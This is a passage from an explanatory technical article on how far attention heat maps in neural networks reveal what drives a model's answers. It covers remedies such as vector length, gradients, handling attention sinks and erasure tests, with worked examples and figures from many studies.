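The original network could not have ranked "great" above "dreadful" for any aspect, because the aspect enters only through the query. The values fitted to the "service" map also reproduce the "food" map to within 0.01, with new shifts and one extra value for the word "service". The map of one sentence therefore pointed to a flaw in the design.

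The revised version multiplies each word's vector by 1 − l/n, where l is the word's distance from the aspect and n is the length of the sentence. The example has eight items, counting the exclamation mark. For "food", the vector of "great" is multiplied by 7/8 and that of "dreadful" by 3/8. For "service", "great" is multiplied by 4/8 and "dreadful" by 6/8. The word values now depend on the aspect, so the ranking of the words can also change with the aspect. For "service", "dreadful" gets a weight between 0.48 and 0.52 at every step, close to the ceiling.

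Here the map helped the developer by turning a wrong answer into a specific suspicion to act on. It is weaker evidence about why the second network was right, because training a new network changes all its parameters, not only the weights on the map, and the example is a single sentence. Tang and colleagues also found that the attention variants they compared performed about equally well on restaurant reviews once they had more than five steps, so the corrected example doesn't show that using position made a network with many steps more accurate overall.

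Some of the remaining errors would be hard to find on a map. The revised network had trouble with "dessert was also to die for!", where the opinion comes from the phrase rather than from "die" or "for" alone. It also had trouble with negation, as in a review that called dinner "never disappointing". Tang and colleagues blame the weighted average, a weak way to combine words. High weights on both "never" and "disappointing" would look sensible, but the network could still give the wrong answer.

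### When the map stops changing

The revised network's maps hardly change from step to step. For "service", at most 6% of the weight moves between two steps, and for "food" at most 9%. Tang and colleagues still report that extra steps consistently raised accuracy in all the versions with position, so the small changes in the maps don't mean that one step would have been enough.

These facts are compatible because each step sets the weights and also updates the network's state, which the map doesn't show. The network transforms its previous state and adds the new read-out. Even if the weights were the same at all five steps, the state after step 5 would differ from the state after step 1, and the classifier uses only the final state.

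A map can also stay stable while extra steps make the model's results worse. In *LoopCoder-v2*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter programming model that ran one, two, three or four loops. The change in attention weights between loops dropped sharply after the second loop and stayed low. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, the score rose from 43.0 with one loop to 64.4 with two, then fell to 27.6 with three and 22.4 with four.

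The model's design explains some of this stability. From the second loop on, each attention layer mixes attention over stored vectors from the first loop with attention over a window of 64 nearby tokens. The first loop's vectors, which never change, contribute more than half of the mix on average. The model's internal vectors still kept changing, and in the four-loop version the last loop changed them more than the second did. Yang and colleagues attribute much of the decline to an offset between neighbouring positions that their parallel design introduces at every loop, so ordinary looped models need not get worse in the same way.

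### From "more" to "insistence"

A dot-product score has no upper limit and lets the top weight move between words. *A Question Answering Approach to Emotion Cause Extraction* (Gui, Hu and colleagues, 2017) uses such a score in a network that identifies which clause of a Chinese news story describes the cause of an emotion. The network's starting query is the emotion word. The paper's example means roughly "the family's insistence moves people even more". The emotion word is "touched", and the cause is "insistence".

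The network gives weights to windows of three neighbouring words. Gui and colleagues label each window by its middle word.

| Middle word | Whole window | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 's | family, 's, insistence | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| insistence | 's, insistence, more | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| more | insistence, more, makes | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
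| makes | more, makes, people | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| people | makes, people, touched | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| *Effective number of windows* | | 3.7 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

Gui and colleagues write that the highest weight is on "more" in the first two steps and moves to "insistence" from the third. This is slightly off for step 2, where the window around "'s" has the highest weight, at 0.3165 against 0.3070 for "more". The difference is tiny, but it is a reason to check a description against the numbers.

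The windows cause a bigger problem for this reading. Three of the five contain the word "insistence", including the one labelled "more". These three hold 0.81 of the weight at step 1 and almost all of it at step 5, so most of what the network read out included "insistence" from the beginning. The weight on the windows that contain "more" also rose, from 0.71 to 0.85, although the label "more" seems to fade from the map. Between these steps, the favoured window moved by one word.

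The map also becomes much sharper, with the effective number of windows falling from 3.7 to 1.6. Gui and colleagues regard the shift at step 3 as a sign that the network finds the important word, and they note that the most accurate version has three steps. But the map is sharpest at step 5, and networks with more than three steps are less accurate. The F-score, which combines the share of proposed causes that are correct with the share of real causes found and is 1 for a perfect result, was 0.652 with one step, 0.680 with two and 0.696 with three. It then fell to 0.668 with five and 0.609 with nine. They attribute the drop to overfitting to a small data set of 2,105 documents.

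Gui and colleagues also checked the weights across their test data. They took the most heavily weighted word in each clause the network selected and counted it as correct if it lay inside the cause that human annotators had marked. The new network had an F-score of 0.62, against 0.56 for a plain memory network that weights single words. This is a better test of plausibility than a chosen map because it covers every case, including the network's mistakes.

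The result is weaker evidence about the attention weights than it seems. A network can pass the test only if it selects the right clause, and the new network was better at that, scoring 0.696 against 0.613. The gap between the two networks is larger for clauses than for words, so the better choice of clause could account for the whole advantage. The test also lacks a simple baseline. If the marked cause fills most of a clause, a word picked at random from the right clause would often count as correct.

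### Tracing errors

Maps are probably most useful for deciding where to look when a model is wrong. A heavily weighted irrelevant word, or a decisive word with almost no weight, suggests something to fix. *Progressive Self-Supervised Attention Learning for Aspect-Level Sentiment Analysis* (2019) traces two such errors to the training data. In one, a network wrongly labelled an opinion neutral and gave "uncomfortable" a weight of only 0.0056. The word had appeared in just two training examples. A new training method increased the attention to it in those examples by a factor of 2.6. In the test sentence, its weight rose to 0.2940, and the network labelled the opinion correctly.

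The other error went the opposite way. "Cute" had appeared mostly in positive training examples, and the network wrongly labelled a sentence containing it positive. The new training method cut the word's weight from 0.1090 to 0.0062, and again the answer became correct. As with the restaurant sentence, training affected the whole network, so the weight may not be the only reason the answers changed. But the explanation is specific enough to check on other rare words, so it is more useful than saying only that the model attends to the wrong things.

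*Deep Memory Networks for Attitude Identification* (Li, Guo and Mei, 2017) compares maps from two networks on the same sentences. The paper's network, AttNet, first determines whether a text mentions a target and then what opinion the text expresses about it, with separate attention weights for the two tasks. In "Highly impressed from the decor to the food to the great night!", the target is the restaurant's ambience. A standard memory network gave high weights to both "decor" and "food" and found no opinion about ambience. AttNet put its weight for detecting the target on "decor" and correctly classified the opinion as positive. The comparison suggests where the standard network went wrong.

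Another of their examples shows that a heat map can fail to explain why two networks give different answers. A diner complains that a waitress could list several ports but didn't know how they tasted or what they cost. The complaint is about service, so the correct answer for the target "drink" is that the text contains no opinion about it. AttNet got this right, while the memory network answered negative, even though their attention weights were almost the same. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to trained matrices that change AttNet's word vectors depending on the target. With these matrices, "did not know" can have one vector when the target is a drink and another when it is the service.

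The matrices also raised AttNet's F-score on restaurant and laptop reviews from about 44 to 46 out of 100. This doesn't prove that they fixed the port example, because the memory network differs from AttNet in other ways too. Still, an error can come from the vectors while the weights look fine, and you can't detect it from a map alone.

### Maps read as reasoning

Hudson and Manning make a stronger claim about the maps of their MAC network. In one example, the network attends first to a green ball, then to a red cylinder to its left, and finally to a yellow cylinder. They regard this as strong evidence that the network follows a chain of relations between objects. In counting questions, the network's first steps focus on words such as "many" and "or", which indicate the kind of operation required. In longer questions, the attention tends to move from the end towards the beginning.

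That backward order makes sense because, in a question about a cylinder to the left of a ball, a person has to find the ball first, even though it comes later in the text. However, the control unit never receives the picture, so the network could also have just learned to go through questions backwards. The attention over the picture is better evidence because, at the second step, it falls on the red cylinder next to the ball and not on other red objects, which requires information about position.

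The maps Hudson and Manning print also come from smaller versions of the network, with three to six steps, while the network behind their main accuracy result has twelve. They found that accuracy improved significantly up to eight steps. Many questions have fewer than twelve objects, so the close match between steps and objects may not hold in the larger network. CLEVR would allow a systematic check, because each question comes with the list of operations that generated it. Someone could count how often the order of attended words agrees with that list.

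For the Universal Transformer, Dehghani and colleagues combine a reading of maps with a count over the test data. The task is to answer questions about short stories, and some answers depend on one sentence of the story, others on two or three. The authors write that attention sharpens around the relevant sentences, much as it would for a person solving the task. They also report how many steps the version with learned halting used, averaged over all positions:

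| Sentences needed for the answer | Average number of steps |
|---|---|
| One | 2.3 ± 0.8 |
| Two | 3.1 ± 1.1 |
| Three | 3.8 ± 2.2 |

Dehghani and colleagues conclude that the model adjusts its number of steps to the number of facts it needs. The average number of steps rises with the number of facts, and the averages cover the whole test set, which makes them more convincing than a few maps. But the stories also get longer. The printed example that needs two sentences has a four-sentence story, while one that needs three has a 38-sentence story. A longer story with more irrelevant sentences could by itself change how many steps the model takes at each position. A fair comparison would use stories of the same length, with questions that need one, two or three of their sentences.

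The averages also hide large differences between positions. In stories that need three facts, many positions stop after one or two steps and only a few continue. Dehghani and colleagues think the model learns to ignore irrelevant sentences this way. That is plausible, but stopping early doesn't prove that a position is ignored, because other positions can still attend to it.

Attention doesn't get steadily sharper with depth in every looped model. *LoopVL* measured attention over picture regions for 32 examples and found that it was generally more concentrated in the second cycle than in the first, but the concentration rose and fell along the way. The paper also cautions that concentrated attention doesn't identify the regions that influence the answer.

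### Three strengths of claim

Much of the confusion about attention maps comes from verbs such as "focuses on", "uses" and "works out". "The model focuses on 'dreadful'" can report a weight, explain an answer or describe a line of thought, and each of these claims needs different evidence. Liang and colleagues examined these claims separately in their study of looped transformers. They first showed that the attention peak advances by one token per loop. They then replaced internal states to test whether those states affected later results, and decoded the states to see whether the expected intermediate answers appeared in order. In some of their other tasks, the models gave correct final answers although many intermediate answers could not be recovered.

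For the restaurant sentence, the printed weights support only the claim in the first row of this table.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The weight went here | "Dreadful" received 0.45 of the weight at step 2. | Correctly recorded weights that reproduce the read-out. For a claim about the model in general, also a random sample of sentences and several seeds. |
| The word affected the answer | The network answered "negative" because of "dreadful". | An intervention on the weight or the word that changes the answer, and a comparison with the same intervention on other words. |
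| The model reasoned in this order | The network first compared the opinion words and then chose the one about the service. | Signs of the expected intermediate result at each step, and interventions showing that later steps depend on it in the predicted way. |

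## Why a heavily weighted word may matter little

In the restaurant map, "dreadful" received 0.45 of the weight at step 2, so the network multiplied the vector at that position by 0.45 and added the result to the read-out. Whether the word mattered also depends on what the vector contained, how the rest of the network responded to it, and whether information reached the answer by another route. The weight can also be misleading because the softmax has to put all of it somewhere, and because training can turn the choice of word into a signal in itself. Each of these five problems has at least a partial remedy.

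### Vectors that contain other words

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes a sentence one word at a time, updating a state at each step. A bidirectional LSTM does this in both directions and joins the two states at each position, so the vector for each word also reflects the words around it. Because the vector at "was" contains information about "dreadful", weight on "was" can convey the negative opinion almost as well as weight on "dreadful".

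In the made-up example below, each vector has a score for "negative", and the network averages the scores using one of two sets of weights.

| Word | Weights A | Weights B | Score of a mixed vector | Score of a separate vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| was | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0 |
| dreadful | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| ! | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0 |

With mixed vectors, the average is 2.15 for weights A and 2.01 for weights B. The standard logistic function turns these into probabilities of 90% and 88%, so two very different maps accompany nearly the same answer. With separate vectors, the probabilities are 92% and 57%. In general, if every vector is the sum of a shared part c and its own part d(i), the read-out is c + Σᵢ a(i) · d(i), because the weights a(i) add up to 1, and changing the weights changes only the second term.

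Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured how similar the vectors are in trained networks. Their LSTM reads in one direction, so each vector reflects only its word and the words before it. They measured conicity, the average cosine between each vector and the mean of all the vectors in the sentence, which is 1 if all the vectors point the same way. The lowest value to expect depends on sentence length, since n vectors at right angles to each other have a conicity of 1/√n, or 0.24 for 17 words. Conicity was between 0.43 and 0.77 in the trained networks, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors in random directions.

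Heavy weight on punctuation is one sign of this problem. On Yelp reviews, punctuation made up 11.0% of the tokens but received 28.6% of the attention. On Amazon reviews, it made up 10.5% and received 34.0%. Mohankumar and colleagues suspect that each word's vector summarises the whole context instead of describing that word. An LSTM has read the entire sentence by the final full stop, so the vector there is a convenient summary.

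The proposed remedy adds the conicity to the quantity that training minimises, so the network is trained both to answer correctly and to keep its vectors apart. The table compares this version with the ordinary LSTM and with a network that has attention but no mixing of words.

| Data set | LSTM: accuracy (conicity) | Diversity training: accuracy (conicity) | No context: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
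| SST, sentences from film reviews | 81.8% (0.68) | 80.0% (0.20) | 80.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 95.6% (0.53) | 95.4% (0.06) | 92.9% |
| bAbI 1, questions about short stories | 99.1% (0.56) | 100.0% (0.07) | 42.0% |
| CNN, questions about news articles | 63.1% (0.45) | 58.2% (0.06) | 37.4% |

Diversity training reduced the share of attention on punctuation to 3.1% on Yelp and 13.8% on Amazon. Accuracy falls slightly on most data sets but noticeably on the news questions. On the film reviews, the network with diversity training is no more accurate than the network without context, which is simpler and whose vectors each represent only one word. Diversity training is more useful for the story questions, which the network without context mostly gets wrong.

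Mohankumar and colleagues also trained a separate network to pick out a small set of words from which the classifier could still predict the label. On the film reviews, these words received 35% of the attention before diversity training and 62% after it, even though the set shrank from 24% to about 18% of the sentence. The improvement was much weaker on Amazon reviews, where attention to the selected words rose from 35% to 40% but the set also grew from 16% to 24% of the text.

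Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, studied bidirectional LSTMs and attributed the problem to the training task, because a network that only has to label a whole sentence gains nothing from keeping information about each word at that word's position. One of their remedies, tying, penalises the squared distance between a word's vector before the LSTM and the vector at the same position after it. Another hides 15% of the words and trains the network both to label the sentence and to guess the hidden words.

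They checked the result by classifying each vector separately. This works because their classifier is linear, so a sentence's score is the weighted average of its vectors' scores. A neutral word should have a probability near 0.5. The table shows the results on the film reviews. F1 is the F-score out of 100, and mutual information measures how much information a vector after the LSTM contains about the word at its position.

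| Training | F1 | Change in F1 when the weights are shuffled | Average probability of the predicted class for one vector | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2 | −5.0 | 0.71 | 2.3 |
| Tying | 83.5 | −18.0 | 0.59 | 4.9 |
| Guessing hidden words | 82.8 | −15.6 | 0.63 | 3.7 |

In the ordinary network, the average position, even counting words like "the", already favours the predicted class by 71% to 29%, so shuffling the weights hardly matters. After tying, the network depends much more on which positions get the weight.

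A third remedy adds the original word vector to the output of the LSTM. It raised mutual information the most, to 5.1, but lowered the average probability only to 0.69. A similar version, which attaches the word vector instead of adding it, lost only 4.7 points of F1 when Tutek and Šnajder shuffled the weights. A vector can thus keep information about its own word and still carry the information about neighbouring words that makes the map misleading.

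Stacking more layers makes the problem worse. In a preliminary experiment on the same reviews, shuffling the weights lowered the ordinary network's score by 5.0 points with one LSTM layer, 1.2 with two and 0.7 with three. With tying, the drop was still 13.9 points at three layers. Looped transformers may have the same problem because they mix the vectors again at every step, but neither of these two papers tested a network that repeats its attention.

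All these remedies require training a new network, and the new network's map doesn't explain the old network's decisions. The simplest option is to attend to plain word vectors from the start, as Tang and colleagues did. When Hudson and Manning tried this with MAC, accuracy fell from 98.9% to 98.3% with all the training data, but from 84.5% to 61.4% with a tenth of it.

### Size and direction

Even if every vector contains only its own word, equal weights can have different effects. Suppose a network decides whether a phrase is positive by adding up the contributions of three words. A word's effect per unit of weight is how much the score for "positive" would change if that word had a weight of 1.

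| Word | Weight | Effect per unit of weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| good | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| not | 0.1 | −3 | −0.3 |

The total is 0.36, so the network leans towards "positive". "The" has the largest weight but contributes the least. "Good" has half that weight and contributes ten times as much, while "not", which has the smallest weight, pulls in the opposite direction. A map of the weights would show a dark cell for "the" and an almost white one for "not".

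One remedy is to multiply each weight by the length of the vector it applies to. In a transformer, this is the vector after the head has transformed it for the read-out. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, did this for all 144 heads of BERT, a transformer trained to fill in hidden words, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Lengths within a head typically varied by 22% of the average, so length affects how much even ordinary words contribute.

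Vector length matters most for the tokens with the largest weights. Earlier work had found that BERT's heads put much of their attention on punctuation and on the separator token, which marks the boundary between two passages. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors of these tokens tend to be short when their weights are large. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for the separator, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. The separator's contribution therefore looks much smaller on a map of weight times length than on a map of weights alone.

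BERT also seems to reduce the influence of common words through the length of their vectors. Rarer words had longer vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and its vector's length. The correlation between frequency rank and attention weight was only 0.06, so the weights alone would not show this effect.

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the method on German-to-English translation, where human annotators had marked which words correspond. For each English word, they took the German word with the highest value and measured the alignment error rate, which is lower when the pairs better match the human ones. In the best layer, the error was 47.7% with weights alone and 41.4% with weight times length. Matching the German word to the English word the network had just received, instead of the one it was about to write, lowered these errors to 29.8% and 25.0%.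 Two standard alignment programs had errors of 28.4% and 21.0%. Including length helped in both settings, but choosing the right row of the map helped more. Agreement with human alignments is also a measure of plausibility, so these results don't establish which words determined the translation.

Because length has no sign, the map can't show whether a word counts for or against a label. If the lengths in the example were 0.1, 2 and 3, "not" would have a value of 0.3 on the map, with no indication that it counts against "positive". Length also includes parts of a vector that the later layers ignore.

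The gradient solves both problems. The gradient of the output with respect to a weight is the rate at which the output changes when that weight increases slightly and the others stay fixed. In the example, it is exactly the effect per unit of weight, so multiplying it by the weight gives the contributions of 0.06, 0.6 and −0.3. In a real network, the output does not change linearly with the weight, so the product is only an estimate, most reliable for small changes.

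In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) tested whether such methods correctly show if an item supports or opposes the network's answer. For each input, they removed the word or picture region with the largest absolute value. The network's confidence in its answer should fall if that value was positive and rise if it was negative, and they counted any other result as a violation. They averaged the results over three ways of removing an item, because removal can produce inputs unlike those in training.

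| Method | Yelp reviews | AG News topics | Questions about pictures (VQA 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Weight × size of the gradient, without its sign | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Weight × sign of the gradient only | 16% | 18% | 27% |

In 40% of the picture questions, removing the most heavily weighted item made the network more confident in its answer. The last two rows help explain why the gradient works. Its sign corrects the direction of a given item's effect, and its size changes which item ranks highest, often to one that supports the answer. Using only the sign or only the size fixes just part of the problem.

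Weighting by vector length did no better than raw attention in this test, as expected, since it can't produce negative values. Liu and colleagues also found that violations became more common as they added layers, including with the gradient methods. The test covers only the top item in each input. The second-largest attention weights mostly had the right sign, so the percentages don't apply to the whole map.

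Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, adapted the gradient method to language models that write one token at a time. For each new token, their method computes the gradient of that token's score with respect to each entry c of an attention layer's output. The value for input token i is

H(i) = max(0, Σ_c g(c) · λ(i) · v(i,c))

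where g(c) is the gradient, v(i,c) is entry c of the token's value vector, and λ(i) is the token's weight. The sum over c is again weight times effect per unit of weight. They then combine the results from several layers.

The maximum turns all negative values into 0, so "not" in the example would disappear from the map. Huang and Chan compute λ(i) by rescaling the raw scores to between 0 and 1 instead of using softmax weights, which are often too concentrated on a few tokens. In experiments with Llama and Mistral models, the method did well when they removed high-valued tokens and measured how much the output changed. When they kept only those tokens and measured how well the output was preserved, no method was consistently best.

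In a recurrent attention model, a weight at step 2 also affects the queries of later steps. The gradient with respect to that weight includes those effects, but the length of the weighted word vector does not.

### Paths around the weights

A bypass is a path by which information about the sentence reaches the answer without passing through the weights on the map. The warning that Rocktäschel and colleagues gave about their entailment network concerned a bypass of this kind. The network computes its final vector as

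h* = tanh(P · r + Q · h)

where r is the read-out from the first sentence, h is the last state of the LSTM that reads the second sentence, and P and Q are trained matrices. This second LSTM starts from the memory that the first LSTM had after reading the first sentence. The state h can therefore contain information about both sentences, and the map shows only what reached the answer through r.

Their results suggest how much information the bypass can carry. A network without attention, which has to pass everything through the LSTM state, labelled up to 81.4% of the test pairs correctly. Attention from only the last state raised this to 82.3%, and attention at every word raised it to 83.5%. The networks were trained separately, so one with attention may rely less on the bypass than one without attention. But it could still label most of these pairs correctly even if its attention map were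 wrong or empty.

MAC's final classifier receives the vector for the whole question as well as the final memory, so information about the question can reach it without passing through the question map. Hudson and Manning added this connection because some parts of a question correspond to nothing in the picture. Removing the connection lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 97.8% with all the training data, and from 84.5% to 64.7% with a tenth of the data.

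The question vector can give the classifier substantial information about the answer. In earlier work on the same test set, a network that saw only the questions answered 46.8% correctly, and always giving the most common answer for each question type scored about 42%. A classifier that sees the question can at least tell whether to answer with a colour, a number or "yes". When MAC answers "yes" to a question containing "or", the map may show weight on "or" even though the classifier got the same information from the question vector.

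With the full training data, removing this bypass lowers MAC's score by only 1.1 points, which may be worth accepting for a map that is easier to interpret. The small loss shows that a network trained without the bypass can learn to manage, but the original network may still rely on it heavily. To find out how much a particular trained network relies on the bypass, someone has to change its question vector and measure the effect.

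In a transformer, each attention layer adds its output to the vector already at each position, so information can bypass attention at every step. If the answer position already contains the opinion from an earlier step, the opinion stays there whatever the current weights are. In a looped transformer with several layers per loop, a map of one layer also leaves out what the other layers add.

A user can usually find the paths that bypass the recorded weights by tracing every connection in the code from the words to the answer. The network by Tang and colleagues has no such paths for the context words, because its starting state contains only the aspect and the other words can enter only through the read-outs. A later step can still rely on what an earlier step read, so the whole map matters, not only its last row.

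### Weight with nowhere useful to go

A softmax always distributes a total weight of 1, so some words get weight even if none is relevant. Rocktäschel and colleagues saw this in their network, which put its attention on function words when the two input sentences were unrelated. They thought the answer then came mostly from the LSTM state.

In language models, the same constraint produces attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of weight but have little relevant content. The sink is usually the first token, often a marker for the start of the text. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in widely used models the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of the heads. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a model with 15 billion parameters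 in which the first token received 46.7% of all attention on average, and 83% in one layer.

The most common explanation is that the sink lets a head do nothing. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) sets out the arithmetic. The value vector of the first token is close to zero, so weight on it adds almost nothing to the read-out. If a(0) is the weight of the sink, then

r ≈ (1 − a(0)) · r′

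where r′ is the read-out the head would produce if the other tokens shared all the weight in the same proportions. The sink works like a volume control. At a weight of 0.95, only a twentieth of r′ gets through.

In the earlier example, "the" contributes only 0.06 to the score of 0.36. Without it, the weights of "good" and "not" would grow to 0.75 and 0.25, and the score would be 0.75. The content of "the" hardly matters, but its weight cuts the score roughly in half by leaving less weight for the other two words. Deleting "the" would therefore change the output, which could make the word look like important evidence.

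BERT's separator fits the same explanation, since Kobayashi and colleagues found that heavily weighted separators have short vectors. But the explanation may be incomplete for the first token in language models. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process text and pictures, cites recent evidence that the sink contains information about the whole input and influences the model's output. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews findings that many of the heads that attend heavily to the sink seem largely redundant, but that removing the start marker can make a model much worse if the model learned to rely on it.

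On a map, a sink appears as a column that stays dark at every step and for every sentence. In a looped model, this could easily be mistaken for a steady focus on the first word. Averaging the map over many sentences reveals the column, and the length of the token's value vector shows whether the token contributes much to the output. Su and colleagues stress that a large weight alone doesn't make a token a sink. Their numerical criterion is that the total weight a token receives from all positions exceeds τ times the average total. Because every row adds up to 1, the average total is 1 and the highest possible total is the number of tokens. The τ of 1,000 they mention can therefore only work for inputs of more than 1,000 tokens, and a 12-token sentence needs a much lower value.

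A full stop that is dark on the heat map may pass on a lot of information or very little. In the LSTMs of Mohankumar and colleagues, its vector may summarise the whole sentence, so a large weight on it passes on a lot. In BERT, its vector tends to be short when the weight is large, so much less gets through. You can't tell the two cases apart from the weights alone, but you can if you multiply the weight by the vector's length or by the gradient.

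For display, the user can rescale the other weights so they add up to 1 and print the sink's original share next to each row. The sink token has to stay in the model's input because the model may need it.

Other remedies change the model so that it no longer needs a sink. A proposal by Miller from 2023, which *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* describes, adds a constant to the denominator of the softmax. With a constant of 1, the formula is

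a(i) = exp s(i) / (1 + Σⱼ exp s(j))

If three words all have a score of −4, the ordinary softmax gives each of them a weight of 0.33. The new formula gives each 0.017, for a total of 0.05. The rows of a map made with the new formula add up to less than 1 by design, and the difference is the weight not assigned to any word.

A learnable sink replaces the constant with a value learned in training. GPT-OSS, OpenAI's family of open-weight models, uses one. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports a test of one in another language model. In some heads the learnable sink took over much of the weight, but in others the first token remained the main sink. The developers left it out of the final model because it added parameters and complexity without fully solving the problem.

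Gated attention, which Su and colleagues present as one of the main recent approaches, multiplies the attention result by a gate that depends on the input. A head can then close its gate instead of putting its weight on the first token. This may produce cleaner maps, but the gate then holds part of the information. A dark cell on "dreadful" means little if the gate is almost closed, so the user has to record the gate values along with the weights.

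### The choice of word as a signal

The pattern of attention weights can itself carry information that later layers use, in addition to the content of the highlighted words. Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020) call this a combinatorial shortcut in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*. This last problem is the hardest to see because the heavily weighted word does affect the answer.

*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the debate, illustrates this with a thought experiment in which someone adds the same meaningless tokens, such as A, B and C, to every document in a collection. Because the tokens appear in every document, they carry no information about whether a document is positive or negative. Yet after training, one of them may look important for the positive class because its vector has become similar to that of "good".

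For this to work, the part of the network that sets the weights must already have some information about the answer. It could then put its weight on A in positive documents and on B in negative ones. The read-out would be close to one of two fixed vectors, and the classifier would only have to learn which vector goes with which class. The map would highlight A or B even though the evidence came from other words.

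A recurrent attention model could use its attention weights to pass a decision from one step to the next. Suppose it reads "dreadful" at step 1, and its state now contains a negative opinion. At step 2, it could put its weight on the exclamation mark for negative sentences and on "the" for positive ones. The weight on the exclamation mark would only pass on the decision made at step 1, but a reader of the map might conclude that the network checked the punctuation before it decided. This example is hypothetical, but nothing in the general design of these networks rules it out.

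Deleting the token doesn't expose the shortcut, because if the classifier has learned to read A as "positive", removing A can change the answer and A's gradient contribution can be large. Comparing the weights across labels is more informative. A sink gets its weight whatever the answer is, while a shortcut token gets more weight for one answer than for another, even though it is equally common in sentences with either answer. A user who can retrain the network can also run the thought experiment by adding a few meaningless tokens to every training sentence and checking whether their weights differ between positive and negative sentences.

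Bai and colleagues propose two training methods to counter combinatorial shortcuts and report that both make attention weights easier to interpret. The scoring formula also matters. A network that scores words with a dot product could favour A for one answer and B for the other, but the original network by Tang and colleagues could not, because it ranks A and B in the same order for every query.

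## Testing whether the weights drive the decision

Finding out whether a heavily weighted word affected the answer requires changing a weight, a word or the network's training. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes attention maps as useful for generating hypotheses, which then need confirmation from a method such as ablation (removing part of a model).

Most of the tests come from a dispute in 2019. Jain and Wallace (*Attention is not Explanation*, 2019) found that a network often gives the same answer with very different maps, and concluded that standard attention doesn't provide meaningful explanations. Serrano and Smith (*Is Attention Interpretable?*, 2019) removed attention weights from trained networks and called attention a noisy predictor of importance. Wiegreffe and Pinter (*Attention is not not Explanation*, 2019) objected to the design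 of Jain and Wallace's experiments and proposed other tests.

| Test | Procedure | What a pass means | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Rank the words by weight and by another measure of importance, then compare the rankings. | The two measures agree, although both could be wrong. | At least one measure ranks the words wrongly, but the test can't tell which. |
| Erasure | Set the largest weight to 0, rescale the others, and compare the effect with that of removing a random word. | The output depended on what the network read at that word. | The word added little, or other words supply the same evidence. |
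| Shuffling | Reassign the weights to the words at random, many times. | It matters where the weight goes. | The read-out is much the same wherever the weight goes. |
| Substitute map | Search for a very different map that gives the same output. | Few other maps lead to this answer. | Other maps would also have led to it. |
| Uniform weights | Train the same design with equal weights on all words. | Learned attention helps on this task. | The task doesn't need attention, so it is a poor place to test it. |
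| Seeds | Train several copies and compare their maps. | The pattern comes from the design and the data. | The pattern may be an accident of one training run. |

Nearly all the experiments in the dispute used networks that attend once. Serrano and Smith's main network has two layers of attention, but they altered only the last. Jain and Wallace included questions about stories, and their network correctly answered 100% of those that need one sentence of the story, 48% of those that need two and 62% of those that need three. Researchers built networks with several attention steps for the harder kinds of question. Those networks need additional tests because a change at one step carries over to the next.

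### Removing the top word

In an invented example of an erasure test, a network attends once to the five words of "nice room but dreadful food" and classifies the opinion as negative or not. Each word vector contains no context and has a fixed score for "negative". The network averages these scores using the attention weights, then applies the logistic function to get a probability.

| Word | Weight | Score for "negative" | Probability of "negative" after removing the word |
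|---|---|---|---|
| nice | 0.25 | −2 | 90% |
| room | 0.05 | 0 | 77% |
| but | 0.15 | 1 | 76% |
| dreadful | 0.50 | 3 | 33% |
| food | 0.05 | 0 | 77% |

For the intact sentence, the average is 0.25 × (−2) + 0.15 × 1 + 0.50 × 3 = 1.15, which gives a probability of 76%. To test "dreadful", we set its weight to 0. The other weights now add up to 0.50, so we divide each by 0.50, which gives 0.50 for "nice", 0.30 for "but", and 0.10 each for "room" and "food". The new average is −1.00 + 0.30 = −0.70, the probability falls to 33%, and the answer changes to "positive".

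For comparison, removing a word chosen at random from the other four changes the probability by an average of 4 percentage points and never changes the answer. The map passes the test for this sentence, but a single pass is weak evidence. A map with random weights would have a one in five chance of putting its largest weight on "dreadful", so the test needs many sentences.

Serrano and Smith rescale the remaining weights because the read-out would otherwise shrink towards zero in a way the network never met in training. *WISH* (2026), a paper on models that process pictures and text, derives the same rescaling for items blocked before the softmax: every remaining weight grows by the same factor. If a is the weight of the removed word, c its score and S the original average, the factor is 1/(1 − a), and the average changes by

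a / (1 − a) × (S − c)

This formula shows two limits of the test. A word with a tiny weight can hardly change the result, whatever its content, and a word whose score is close to the average has almost no effect, even if its weight is large. In the example, "but" has three times the weight of "room", yet removing "but" changes the probability less than removing "room" does.

Serrano and Smith ran the test on four datasets, one of questions classified by topic and three of reviews classified by rating, each with five or ten classes. Their main network attends first to the words within each sentence and then to the sentences, and they removed whole sentences at the second stage.

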